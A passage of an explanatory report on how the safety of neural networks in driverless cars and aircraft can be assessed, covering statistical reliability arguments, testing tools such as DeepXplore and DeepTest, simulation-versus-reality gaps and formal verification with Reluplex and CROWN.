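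They first considered whether the improvement in a program's reliability as testers remove faults could predict when it will be reliable enough. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one correction to less than 0.001 after six. On that trend, the program would reach the target after programmers removed 23 faults, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

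Littlewood and Strigini argue that testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In one command and control system they studied, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time between failures less than quadrupled. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

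Butler and Finelli also examined a form of redundancy in which three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer that at least two versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate and calculate the rate for the whole system.

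Separately written programs don't fail independently, partly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Without independence, engineers have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes about as long as testing an ultra-reliable system directly.

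Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other direction and asked what a clean record predicts. They used Bayesian inference, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no information and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

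After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore 50 percent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. An observer can be more confident than this only if they already had good reason for confidence before the test. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, the observer must essentially have believed it from the start.

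Both papers are more than thirty years old and concern hand-written programs. But their calculations of test time use only the record of failures, not the code, so they apply equally to a neural network.

### Why accuracy is not a failure rate

Developers usually report a network's accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it gets right. If a car's camera takes 30 frames a second and its network is right about 99.9 percent of them, the network gets 108 of the 108,000 frames in an hour of driving wrong. Human drivers travelling at 25 mph go about 3.7 million hours between deaths, or 400 billion frames at that rate. If every wrong frame killed someone, the network would have to make about 400 million times fewer errors to match human drivers.

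Most wrong frames do no harm, though. Some mistakes, such as labelling a bus as a truck, don't affect the driving, and others are too brief to matter. If the 108 wrong frames occur singly, software that tracks objects from one frame to the next can ignore nearly all of them. But with the same 99.9 percent accuracy, the 108 frames could also come in a row and last 3.6 seconds. At 74 mph a car covers about 119 metres in that time, roughly the distance a driver at Williston would have needed to react and stop.

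Errors tend to cluster because successive frames show almost the same scene. A network that fails to recognise the side of a trailer in one frame will probably fail again a thirtieth of a second later. This similarity also makes a test set less informative than the same number of independent frames would be. Ten thousand frames from 20 drives may include only 20 combinations of weather and light.

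It is more useful to count encounters than frames:

dangerous failures per hour = relevant encounters per hour × share the network misses for too long × share nothing else catches

Suppose a car meets a crossing truck once every 100 hours, the network misses one such truck in 1,000 for long enough to matter, and the other sensors fail to catch one in 100 of those. That makes one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. An accuracy figure doesn't provide any of these three rates. Measuring the network's miss rate requires a test with thousands of separate crossing trucks. The other sensors' miss rate has to be measured on the trucks the network missed, because conditions such as heavy rain can impair several sensors at once.

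Accuracy also depends on the mix of pictures. Suppose a network gets 0.05 percent of ordinary scenes and 10 percent of unusual ones wrong. If unusual scenes make up 0.5 percent of the test set, the overall error rate is about 0.1 percent. On a road where they make up 5 percent, the same network's error rate is about 0.55 percent. The National Academies describe this problem in medicine, when a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans, uses an imaging system trained at a university hospital.

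### Starting from a justified belief

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to count evidence from before the road test without giving it too much weight. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied it to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs an initial probability for every possible failure rate, and a small change in those probabilities can change the result. The conservative version needs only a partial initial belief and assumes the worst about everything else.

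For example, developers might be 90 percent sure, from the design and earlier tests, that their car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The method assumes that in those 90 percent of cases the rate is exactly a hundredth. It puts the other 10 percent just above the human rate, where an unsafe car has the best chance of producing a clean record. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is at least

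θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

where θ is the initial 90 percent, ε is a hundredth of the human rate and p is the human rate.

With these numbers, the developers reach 95 percent confidence after about 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If they start out only 50 percent sure, they need about 273 million miles, so the belief barely reduces the driving required. If they start out 10 percent sure, they need about 480 million.

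A single death during the test can also erase this benefit. Suppose one occurs, and the developers think the car's death rate could be as low as a thousandth of the human rate but no lower. The worst case is then that the 90 percent applies to a car this safe, because such a car would be very unlikely to have killed anyone. The required distance rises to about 700 million miles, more than the simple method needs after one death.

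The argument therefore depends on whether the initial belief is justified. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao and colleagues propose basing that belief on how developers trained and verified the network, then updating it with data from operation. This makes the argument explicit, so that a regulator can question each part. But how much confidence the test results and mathematical checks justify is still largely a matter of judgement, and starting 90 percent sure rather than 50 percent sure changes the required driving by 200 million miles.

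### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Another reply is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a response to the RAND report. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in a driverless car, so fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year, would be enough to show that the crash rate was no worse than for human drivers.

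This assumes that a crash is about as likely to kill when software is driving as when a person is. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If software halved the number of crashes but each one was three times as likely to kill, deaths would rise by half. This could happen with software that is good at avoiding minor bumps but sometimes fails to brake at all. At Williston, the Tesla passed under the trailer and lost its roof, and a seat belt offers little protection in such a crash.

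The human benchmark is also less certain for crashes, because people don't report all of them. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimate that includes unreported crashes is 382. A company that records every contact its cars make will look worse than it should when compared with the first figure. Serious injuries are a reasonable compromise, since they are more frequent than deaths and more closely related to deaths than minor crashes are.

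### Driving in simulation

Simulation can easily supply the distance. A thousand computers, each simulating driving at an average of 25 mph and running ten times faster than real time, would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks. Testers can also simulate only dangerous situations and weight each result by how often the situation occurs on real roads.

Simulated driving can measure a failure rate only if the network makes the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, and each situation occurs about as often in the simulator as on the road. If testers assume that a certain kind of near-collision happens once in a million miles, and it really happens ten times as often, their estimate of the resulting crashes will be ten times too low. The estimate will also leave out crashes in any situation that nobody thought to include, however many miles are simulated.

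Butler and Finelli considered accelerated testing for aircraft and found it promising only for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. For a system that receives one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, they calculated about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs every second, so they need far more testing. Butler and Finelli also noted that someone has to decide whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

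### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations concern one version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction could make the system. They see no way to be confident in a correction except to run the new version for a long time without the correction causing a failure.

For example, suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death but has used five versions of its software, each for 55 million miles. The current version's record gives an upper bound of 3/55 million, or about 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five times the human rate. The developers can use the full 275 million miles only if they assume that no update made the cars more dangerous.

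That assumption is often plausible. Most updates are meant to improve the software, and developers can rerun old tests before releasing them. Discarding all earlier evidence because of a small change to the navigation display would be wasteful. Engineers of conventional machines often build trust this way, replacing one weak part and testing the new one separately.

A retrained neural network is harder to treat this way, because there may be no separate part to test. The old miles are still evidence about the developers' methods and about any components they didn't change. In a conservative Bayesian analysis, those miles could support the initial belief about the new version, provided the developers can justify how much of the old record applies to it. If they can't, even a fleet of 10,000 cars would have to drive day and night for another six weeks after each update.

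## Can testing find a network's dangerous errors before people are hurt?

Testing can find many of a network's dangerous errors before anyone is hurt, some of them within seconds. But testers need a situation to try and a way to tell that the network's answer is wrong. They miss errors in situations nobody thought of, and errors shared by all the systems they compare. A simulator can cover far more situations than a test track, but failures in simulation only partly match those on a real vehicle.

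### How networks go wrong

Developers usually split their labelled pictures at random, train the network on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. Both parts come from the same recordings, so a situation missing from the training pictures is probably missing from the test pictures too. A network can therefore score very well and still fail on rare cases. *DeepXplore*, a paper by Pei and colleagues, describes a hypothetical network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. If the network has come to associate red with cars, it may label a clown with a red nose as a car. Randomly chosen test pictures are unlikely to reveal this error, because very few contain a red nose.

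A network can also fail because conditions change after training, as NVIDIA's car did in Las Vegas when the sun came out. A test set recorded in the rain would not have revealed this distribution shift.

Other errors come from the way networks calculate. Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a unit has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. If someone raises every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, the unit's weighted sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.05. Researchers use changes matched to the weights to make "adversarial examples", pictures that look unchanged to a person but get a different label from the network.

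Networks can also be wrong with great confidence. A classifier typically turns its raw scores z into probabilities p with the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a network gives a picture of an overturned truck a score of 4 for "sky", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "sign". The softmax formula, which converts scores to probabilities, gives "sky" 94 percent. The formula only compares the available labels with one another, so a high probability doesn't show that the picture resembles anything in the training data.

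Pavlitska and colleagues think that better data or training can often fix errors caused by poor data, but that sensitivity to small changes may be inherent in the technology. They also list slowness as a hazard, since a correct answer is useless if it arrives too late for the vehicle to brake. Measuring accuracy on stored pictures doesn't test whether the network answers in time.

### Full code coverage from one picture

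Testers of conventional software look for untested code. Pei and colleagues showed that this helps little with a neural network. For most of the networks they examined, a single randomly chosen input ran all the code but activated less than 10 percent of the network's units, or neurons.

They proposed measuring the neurons instead:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test / all neurons

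Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that tests activate. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold the tester chooses. The idea is that a neuron no test has activated may contain an undetected error, like a branch of a program no test has run. Ten random inputs were enough to run all the code in each of the 15 networks. With a threshold of 0.75, the same inputs activated from 0.3 percent of the neurons in a large network that sorts photographs to 33 percent in a small one that reads handwritten digits.

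### How DeepXplore finds disagreements

Neuron coverage doesn't measure whether a network's answers are right, so DeepXplore, a tool built by Pei and colleagues, compares several networks trained for the same task. If two of them disagree about a picture, at least one must be wrong, and nobody has to label the picture first. Software engineers call this differential testing and have long used it on conventional programs such as compilers.

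DeepXplore starts with a picture x to which all the networks give the same answer c, for example "car". It picks one network, j, at random and looks for a change to the picture that lowers that network's probability for "car" while keeping the others' high. It also picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet and tries to raise its output. The search combines these aims by maximising

(sum of F_k(x)[c] over all networks k except j) − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

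Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to answer c, f_n(x) is the output of the chosen neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. DeepXplore uses calculus to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, shifts the pixels accordingly, and repeats this until the networks disagree. Training uses the same calculus on fixed pictures to adjust the weights, which DeepXplore leaves unchanged.

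The invented truck detector from earlier can show one such step. Before retraining its score was 0.7x₁ + x₂, and afterwards it was 1.2x₁ + 1.1x₂, where x₁ measures the pale rectangle and x₂ the visible wheels. Both versions report an obstacle above 1. A truck with clearly visible wheels (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.6) scores 1.3 and 1.86, so they agree. To make the old version miss the truck, with λ₁ = 2 and no neuron term, the search maximises

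(1.2x₁ + 1.1x₂) − 2(0.7x₁ + x₂) = −0.2x₁ − 0.9x₂

x₂ has the larger coefficient, so the search mainly hides the wheels. A step of size 0.5 gives x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.15. The scores are now 0.78 and about 1.25, and only the new version reports an obstacle. A person still has to decide whether the picture shows a truck that the old version missed or a harmless object that the new version would brake for. With three or more networks, DeepXplore can take a majority vote instead.

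Without limits, the search could produce pictures that no camera would ever take. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed the tool to alter photographs and road scenes only by brightening or darkening the whole picture, covering one small rectangle, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on the lens.

DeepXplore, a testing tool, was tried on 15 networks and five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps. On a laptop, it found about one input per second on which the networks disagreed. In the best-known example, a steering network based on NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design correctly turned left for a picture of a road. When the tool darkened the picture slightly, the network turned right, towards the guardrail. The test used only pictures, not a car, and an error on one frame might not cause a crash. But darkness usually lasts for many frames, so the error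 could repeat.

The test pictures can also help repair a network. Pei and colleagues retrained three digit readers with 100 of these pictures, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percent more than with the same number of random or adversarial pictures.

### Rain, fog and a rule about steering

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, found a way to test a single network without a second one to compare it with. Nobody can write down the right steering angle for every possible picture, but fog or a slight blur should hardly change it. A rule that relates the answers to two versions of an input is a "metamorphic relation". DeepTest takes a road picture for which a human driver's steering angle is known, alters it, and reports an error unless

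(human's angle − network's angle for the altered picture)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures, and λ sets how much worse the network may do on altered ones. The alterations include changes in brightness and contrast, small shifts and rotations, blur, rain and fog. The tool also combines alterations, keeping the combinations that activate new neurons.

Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a steering competition run by the online school Udacity. With λ = 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. The researchers checked these by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

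The total depends heavily on the tolerance, falling from nearly 40,000 at λ = 1 to about 3,500 at λ = 10 with the other settings unchanged. The errors are also very unevenly spread. Fog pictures given to one network produced 4,112 of the 6,339 errors, while the other two networks made 336 fog errors between them. The count is therefore useful for showing developers where a particular network is weak, but it doesn't estimate how often a car would go wrong. Retraining one of the networks with rain and fog pictures cut its mean squared error on new fog pictures from 0.18 to 0.10.

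DeepTest's artificial weather may not be realistic enough. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, reports an objection from the developers of a rival tool, *DeepRoad* (2018). They argued that drawing lines over a picture doesn't reproduce rain and that mixing in a smoke effect doesn't reproduce fog. DeepRoad instead uses a generative network to produce rainy and snowy versions of road scenes. An error on a more realistic picture is more relevant to real driving, but it doesn't show that the network would make the same error in real snow. DeepTest also checked only steering, because the three networks it tested could not brake.

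### Does higher neuron coverage mean better tests?

DeepXplore and DeepTest are both designed to increase neuron coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether this leads to better tests. They generated 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each for eight networks, two of which steered cars. They used two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term that pushed more neurons to activate. They varied the strength of that term to produce suites with different coverage and see whether higher coverage went with more errors.

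Testing eight networks with two methods and four activation thresholds gave 64 results. Higher coverage was strongly correlated with more errors in only 2 of them, and was correlated with fewer errors in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural. The altered pictures fooled the networks an average of 65 percent of the time when coverage was given no weight, and 35 percent of the time at the highest weight.

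Some of that drop is unsurprising, because a search with two aims usually does worse on each. The "errors" were also adversarial examples, which may have little to do with failures such as not detecting a truck. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless. The original DeepXplore results support their warning. In three runs on handwritten digits, adding the coverage goal raised coverage by little more than one percentage point, and the tool found between 76 and 109 fewer disagreements. The pictures it found were more varied, which was the purpose of the coverage goal.

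*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication by other researchers, confirmed that coverage-driven methods find fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient towards an error. But retraining a network on examples from the gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had found. The two approaches therefore seem to expose partly different weaknesses, which is a reason to keep using coverage-driven methods.

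One of the more elaborate measures, Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary, and how much they vary together, across a set of tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC isn't a proper measure of coverage, because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, reduces it to 62.5.

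The inventors of NLC dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but that makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the score is 62.5, but if they come last, they are ignored and the score stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 percent below the highest. They also found that the last layer of each network contributed more than 89 percent of the total, which hides how well the tests exercised the other layers. And because NLC has no maximum, testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

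Kim and colleagues also questioned how the inventors of NLC had validated it. The inventors assumed that ordinary test pictures reveal faults better than pictures altered too little to change the network's answers. When Kim and colleagues tested this on 101 deliberately flawed networks, the altered pictures exposed 46 of them and the ordinary pictures exposed 44. This small difference doesn't support the inventors' assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how well they help find varied, realistic faults, and note that the field still lacks a comprehensive collection of real faults.

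### When every system makes the same mistake

Differential testing has a more basic limit that doesn't depend on neuron coverage. It finds errors by looking for disagreement between networks, so it misses any mistake they all make. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such shared mistakes unlikely, because developers build and train most networks independently.

Most systems can be wrong together, as the automatic braking systems of 2016 probably would have been. None of the manufacturers that NHTSA surveyed after the Williston crash had designed theirs for crossing traffic, so most or all of the systems would probably not have braked for a trailer seen from the side. DeepXplore would have taken "no obstacle" as the agreed answer and searched for changes to the input that made one system disagree. If a change in lighting had led one system to brake, a majority vote would have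 marked that system as wrong, and retraining it on that result would have taught it to ignore the trailer.

The systems agreed because their makers had limited automatic braking to the same uses. Networks can also agree because they learned from similar data. Pei and colleagues trained the three steering networks they compared on the same recordings, and all three were variants of one NVIDIA design.

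Suppose each of three networks misses one crossing truck in 100. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same truck one time in a million. But if half of each network's misses come from a shared gap in their data, all three miss the same truck about one time in 200, and comparing their outputs will never reveal the miss. Knight and Leveson found that hand-written programs also share failures.

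Cross-checking works best when the systems differ. In one of Pei and colleagues' experiments, DeepXplore took about 257 steps on average to find a disagreement between two digit readers whose training sets differed by 10,000 pictures, but found none within 1,000 steps when the sets differed by only one. Agreement between two very similar networks is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

DeepTest has a different limitation. It checks whether a network's answer holds when the weather or camera angle changes, but none of its alterations puts a truck across an empty road.

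### Scenarios and simulators

Testers can catch a mistake that every system makes only if someone has stated what the car should do, such as brake for a trailer crossing its path. Scenario-based testing starts from such statements. A scenario describes a road, the weather, the other road users and how they move. Engineers write scenarios by hand, generate them by varying numbers such as speed and distance, or reconstruct them from driving logs and crash reports.

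A simulator then runs the driving software through the scenario. Each steering or braking command changes where the simulated car goes and what its sensors pick up next. A recording, by contrast, follows the original route whatever the software does.

Simulation also lets developers test many variations. If a crossing-truck scenario has six adjustable quantities, such as the two vehicles' speeds and the height of the sun, and each has ten values, there are a million combinations. At 20 seconds per combination, a thousand computers would finish in under six hours. A single test track, at ten minutes per combination, would take 19 years.

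Simulated tests can also help explain a failure. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, pairs each familiar route with a second one in the same location and traffic, but with one deliberate change. If the software completes the first route but fails the second, the change probably caused the failure. The researchers use the tests to compare driving systems and don't argue that the results carry over to real roads.

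### How well simulated failures match real ones

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality, which gives engineers false confidence, or produce failures that don't, which wastes their time. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) reports both problems in the same set of experiments.

The researchers used a small model car on indoor tracks, along with a simulated copy of the car and the tracks. They tested two driving systems. One was a single network, trained on real recordings from one of the rooms, that steered from a camera picture. The other used lidar to locate obstacles and conventional software to plan a path around them. The researchers ran matching tests with the real car, in pure simulation, and in two mixed forms. In one mixed form, the real car drove but the driving system received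 only simulated sensor data. In the other, known as mixed reality, they inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

| Test | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a curve | 0 of 5 runs failed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, same course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
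| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the difficult course, the camera network performed much worse in simulation than in reality, while the lidar system performed much better. The camera network had learned from real pictures, so the simulated ones may have been unfamiliar enough to cause errors. In the unfamiliar room, simulation didn't reveal a real distribution shift, probably because it didn't reproduce how different the room looked.

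To find out why the real lidar system had failed, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs, in simulation and with the real car. The failures had therefore come from obstacle detection, and the simulated lidar was too clean to reproduce them.

These were a few runs with a toy-sized car, so the failure rates are weak evidence about road vehicles. But they show that a car can pass a test in simulation and fail it every time in reality. Mixed reality matched the real results much better, though it needs a real vehicle and a real place to drive, so it loses much of simulation's speed.

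There is little evidence on how often simulated and real tests of full-size cars give different verdicts. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 used measurements from at least two of four areas (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes such as collisions), and three covered all four. Many of the studies show that simulated images have become more realistic, but this may not change how the car drives. A small timing error, however, can turn a pass into a fail if the car brakes at the last moment. The reviewers call for experiments that run the same tests in simulation and in reality and count how often the verdicts differ, and in which direction.

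In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, people who test driving systems said that a simulator good enough for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. Shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce. The network in the car may also differ from the one developers first tested, because engineers may store its weights less precisely or remove some of them to fit it into the car's computer. They then have to test it again.

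### What closed-course tests add

Testing on a closed course avoids much of the simulation problem, because the car uses its real sensors and brakes, and a dummy vehicle can replace the truck. In track tests after the Williston crash, NHTSA exposed the weakness with crossing vehicles without thousands of runs or access to the software, because it already knew which situation to try.

Closed courses are much worse at showing that failures are rare. If a car detected a crossing trailer in all 300 test runs, that would show with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most 1 percent of such trailers, by the rule of dividing three by the number of failure-free trials. This limit applies only to trailers and weather like those tested. Some researchers use chambers that produce artificial rain or fog, but no team can stage every combination of weather, light and traffic.

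Developers can combine the two methods by using simulation to decide which tests to repeat on a track. If a car stops half a metre short of a simulated truck, a small error in the simulated brakes could reverse the result. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating such results as inconclusive and using them to decide where physical tests or better models are most needed. This makes good use of limited track time, but it won't reveal a failure like that of the real camera network, which passed every simulated run but failed in the unfamiliar room.

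### Using large models to write requirements and tests

Scenario testing depends on someone thinking of the scenario. Researchers are now trying to use large AI models for part of this work. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a system under development at NASA's Ames Research Center that would turn requirements in ordinary English into tests.

A language model would first rewrite a requirement in a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one meaning. Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous, so the model would produce several versions. For example, "The car shall brake when a vehicle crosses" could refer to any crossing vehicle or only to one in the car's lane. The system would then show an engineer situations in which the versions differ, and the engineer would reject the versions that don't match what was intended. Other software would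 translate the remaining version into formal logic, check it for conflicts with other requirements and derive test cases from it. An image generator would turn the test cases into pictures and videos.

The proposal also includes a new kind of coverage, in which a vision-language model scores how well a picture matches a phrase such as "truck seen from the side" or "heavy fog". If the score is above a threshold, the picture counts as covering that feature. Developers could then search a million unlabelled pictures for conditions that their tests leave out. This is closer to what a safety engineer needs than neuron coverage is, because people can understand and fill a gap such as a missing side view of a truck.

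The shared-mistake problem can affect this method too. The vision-language model is itself a neural network, and if its training data contained few overturned trucks, it may also fail to recognise them in the test pictures. A language model may also leave out the same unusual scenarios that human engineers forget. Mavridou and colleagues have a person approve each requirement, which guards against misreadings but not omissions. They present the system as a research idea and don't report how many errors it finds.

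## Can a neural network be proved safe mathematically?

A mathematical proof can show that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined set. A test covers only the inputs someone tried. Proofs work best for small networks with a few numerical inputs, such as those developed for aircraft collision avoidance. For networks that interpret camera images, nobody can define a correct answer mathematically, so most proofs show only that tiny changes to a given picture don't change the network's answer. Even a complete proof about a network doesn't establish that the aircraft or car it controls is safe.

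### Stating the problem

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property. For a network f, the property usually has this form:

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y

A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If the verifier shows that none exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input to confirm the violation.

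In one property of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, the input set X contains every encounter in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at 960 feet per second or more, while the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more. The output set Y contains every output in which "clear of conflict", the instruction not to turn, does not have the best score. X is infinite because each distance, angle and speed can take any value in its range.

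### Why each unit can double the work

The units in these networks output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs plus its constant. Engineers call such a unit a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". It outputs 3 when z is 3 and 0 when z is −2.

If it were known for every unit whether z was positive or negative, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But z may be positive for some inputs in X and negative for others, and then the verifier may have to check both cases. Two such units give up to four combinations, and n give up to 2ⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so it could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

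Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. In a standard kind of logic puzzle, the solver must set many variables to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. The paper shows how to turn any such puzzle into a question about a ReLU network, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on all of these puzzles. But many units in a real network are always positive or always negative on the set of inputs being checked, so the verifier doesn't need to consider both cases for them.

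### An example by hand

Take a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) never exceeds 1.5. This is true because f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, tracks only the smallest and largest value each part can take. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2. Since x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. The interval [−1, 2] contains the true range, [0, 1], but it doesn't prove the property. The difference could reach 2 only if x were 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it doesn't record that both units receive the same x.

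The remedy is to split the range at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and to keep the expressions in terms of x:

- From 0 to 1, the second unit outputs zero, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- From 1 to 2, both units are on, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

So f never exceeds 1, and therefore never exceeds 1.5. The proof works because the two x's cancel. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because interval arithmetic on the right half puts the first unit between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the upper bound is still 2.

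### Exact solving

Reluplex, the program Katz and colleagues built, searches for an exact solution. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU as two variables, the value before and after negatives are set to zero, and at first allows the two to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Meanwhile, it keeps narrowing the range of each variable. After it had split about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the narrower ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

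Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours per question. The best of the five solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Bound propagation with branching

The other family of methods starts with approximate bounds and refines them only where necessary. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the main version, called CROWN. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

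λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where λ can be any slope from 0 to 1. In the example above, the second unit has z = x − 1. Putting the lower line in its place gives

f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1)

The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − λ. A slope of λ = 0 gives a bound of 2, no better than interval arithmetic. A slope of 0.5 gives 1.5, which is just enough to prove the property, and a slope of 1 gives the true maximum of 1. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to get the tightest bound, so it could prove this property without splitting.

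In larger networks, good slopes are often not enough to prove the property. The verifier then splits the input range, or one unit, into two cases and computes new bounds for each. It discards the cases where the new bounds prove the property and splits the rest again. This method is called branch and bound. Graphics processors can handle thousands of cases at once. If the verifier stops early, it returns "unknown" rather than a false proof.

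Loose bounds get much worse with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic for some of the inner layers, the final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network, but by at least 750 in a six-layer one.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties on the 45 early ACAS Xu networks, each of which has five inputs, 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Seven of the ten were:

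| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the instruction is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| The same, if the intruder is ahead and flying away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
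| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the instruction is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the instruction is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the instruction is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last instruction was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

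The refuted property exposed a real mistake, an input for which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining. Another property held for only one of 36 networks. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring instruction when the intruder was distant and slow. The researchers decided that this property had been too strict and that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. An attempted proof can therefore reveal a mistake in the specification as well as in the network.

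The proved properties cover fewer situations than they seem to. The property about an approaching intruder applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more. The proof therefore covers roughly the last second before they meet, when even the strongest available turn, 3 degrees per second, can hardly help.

### The size of network now within reach

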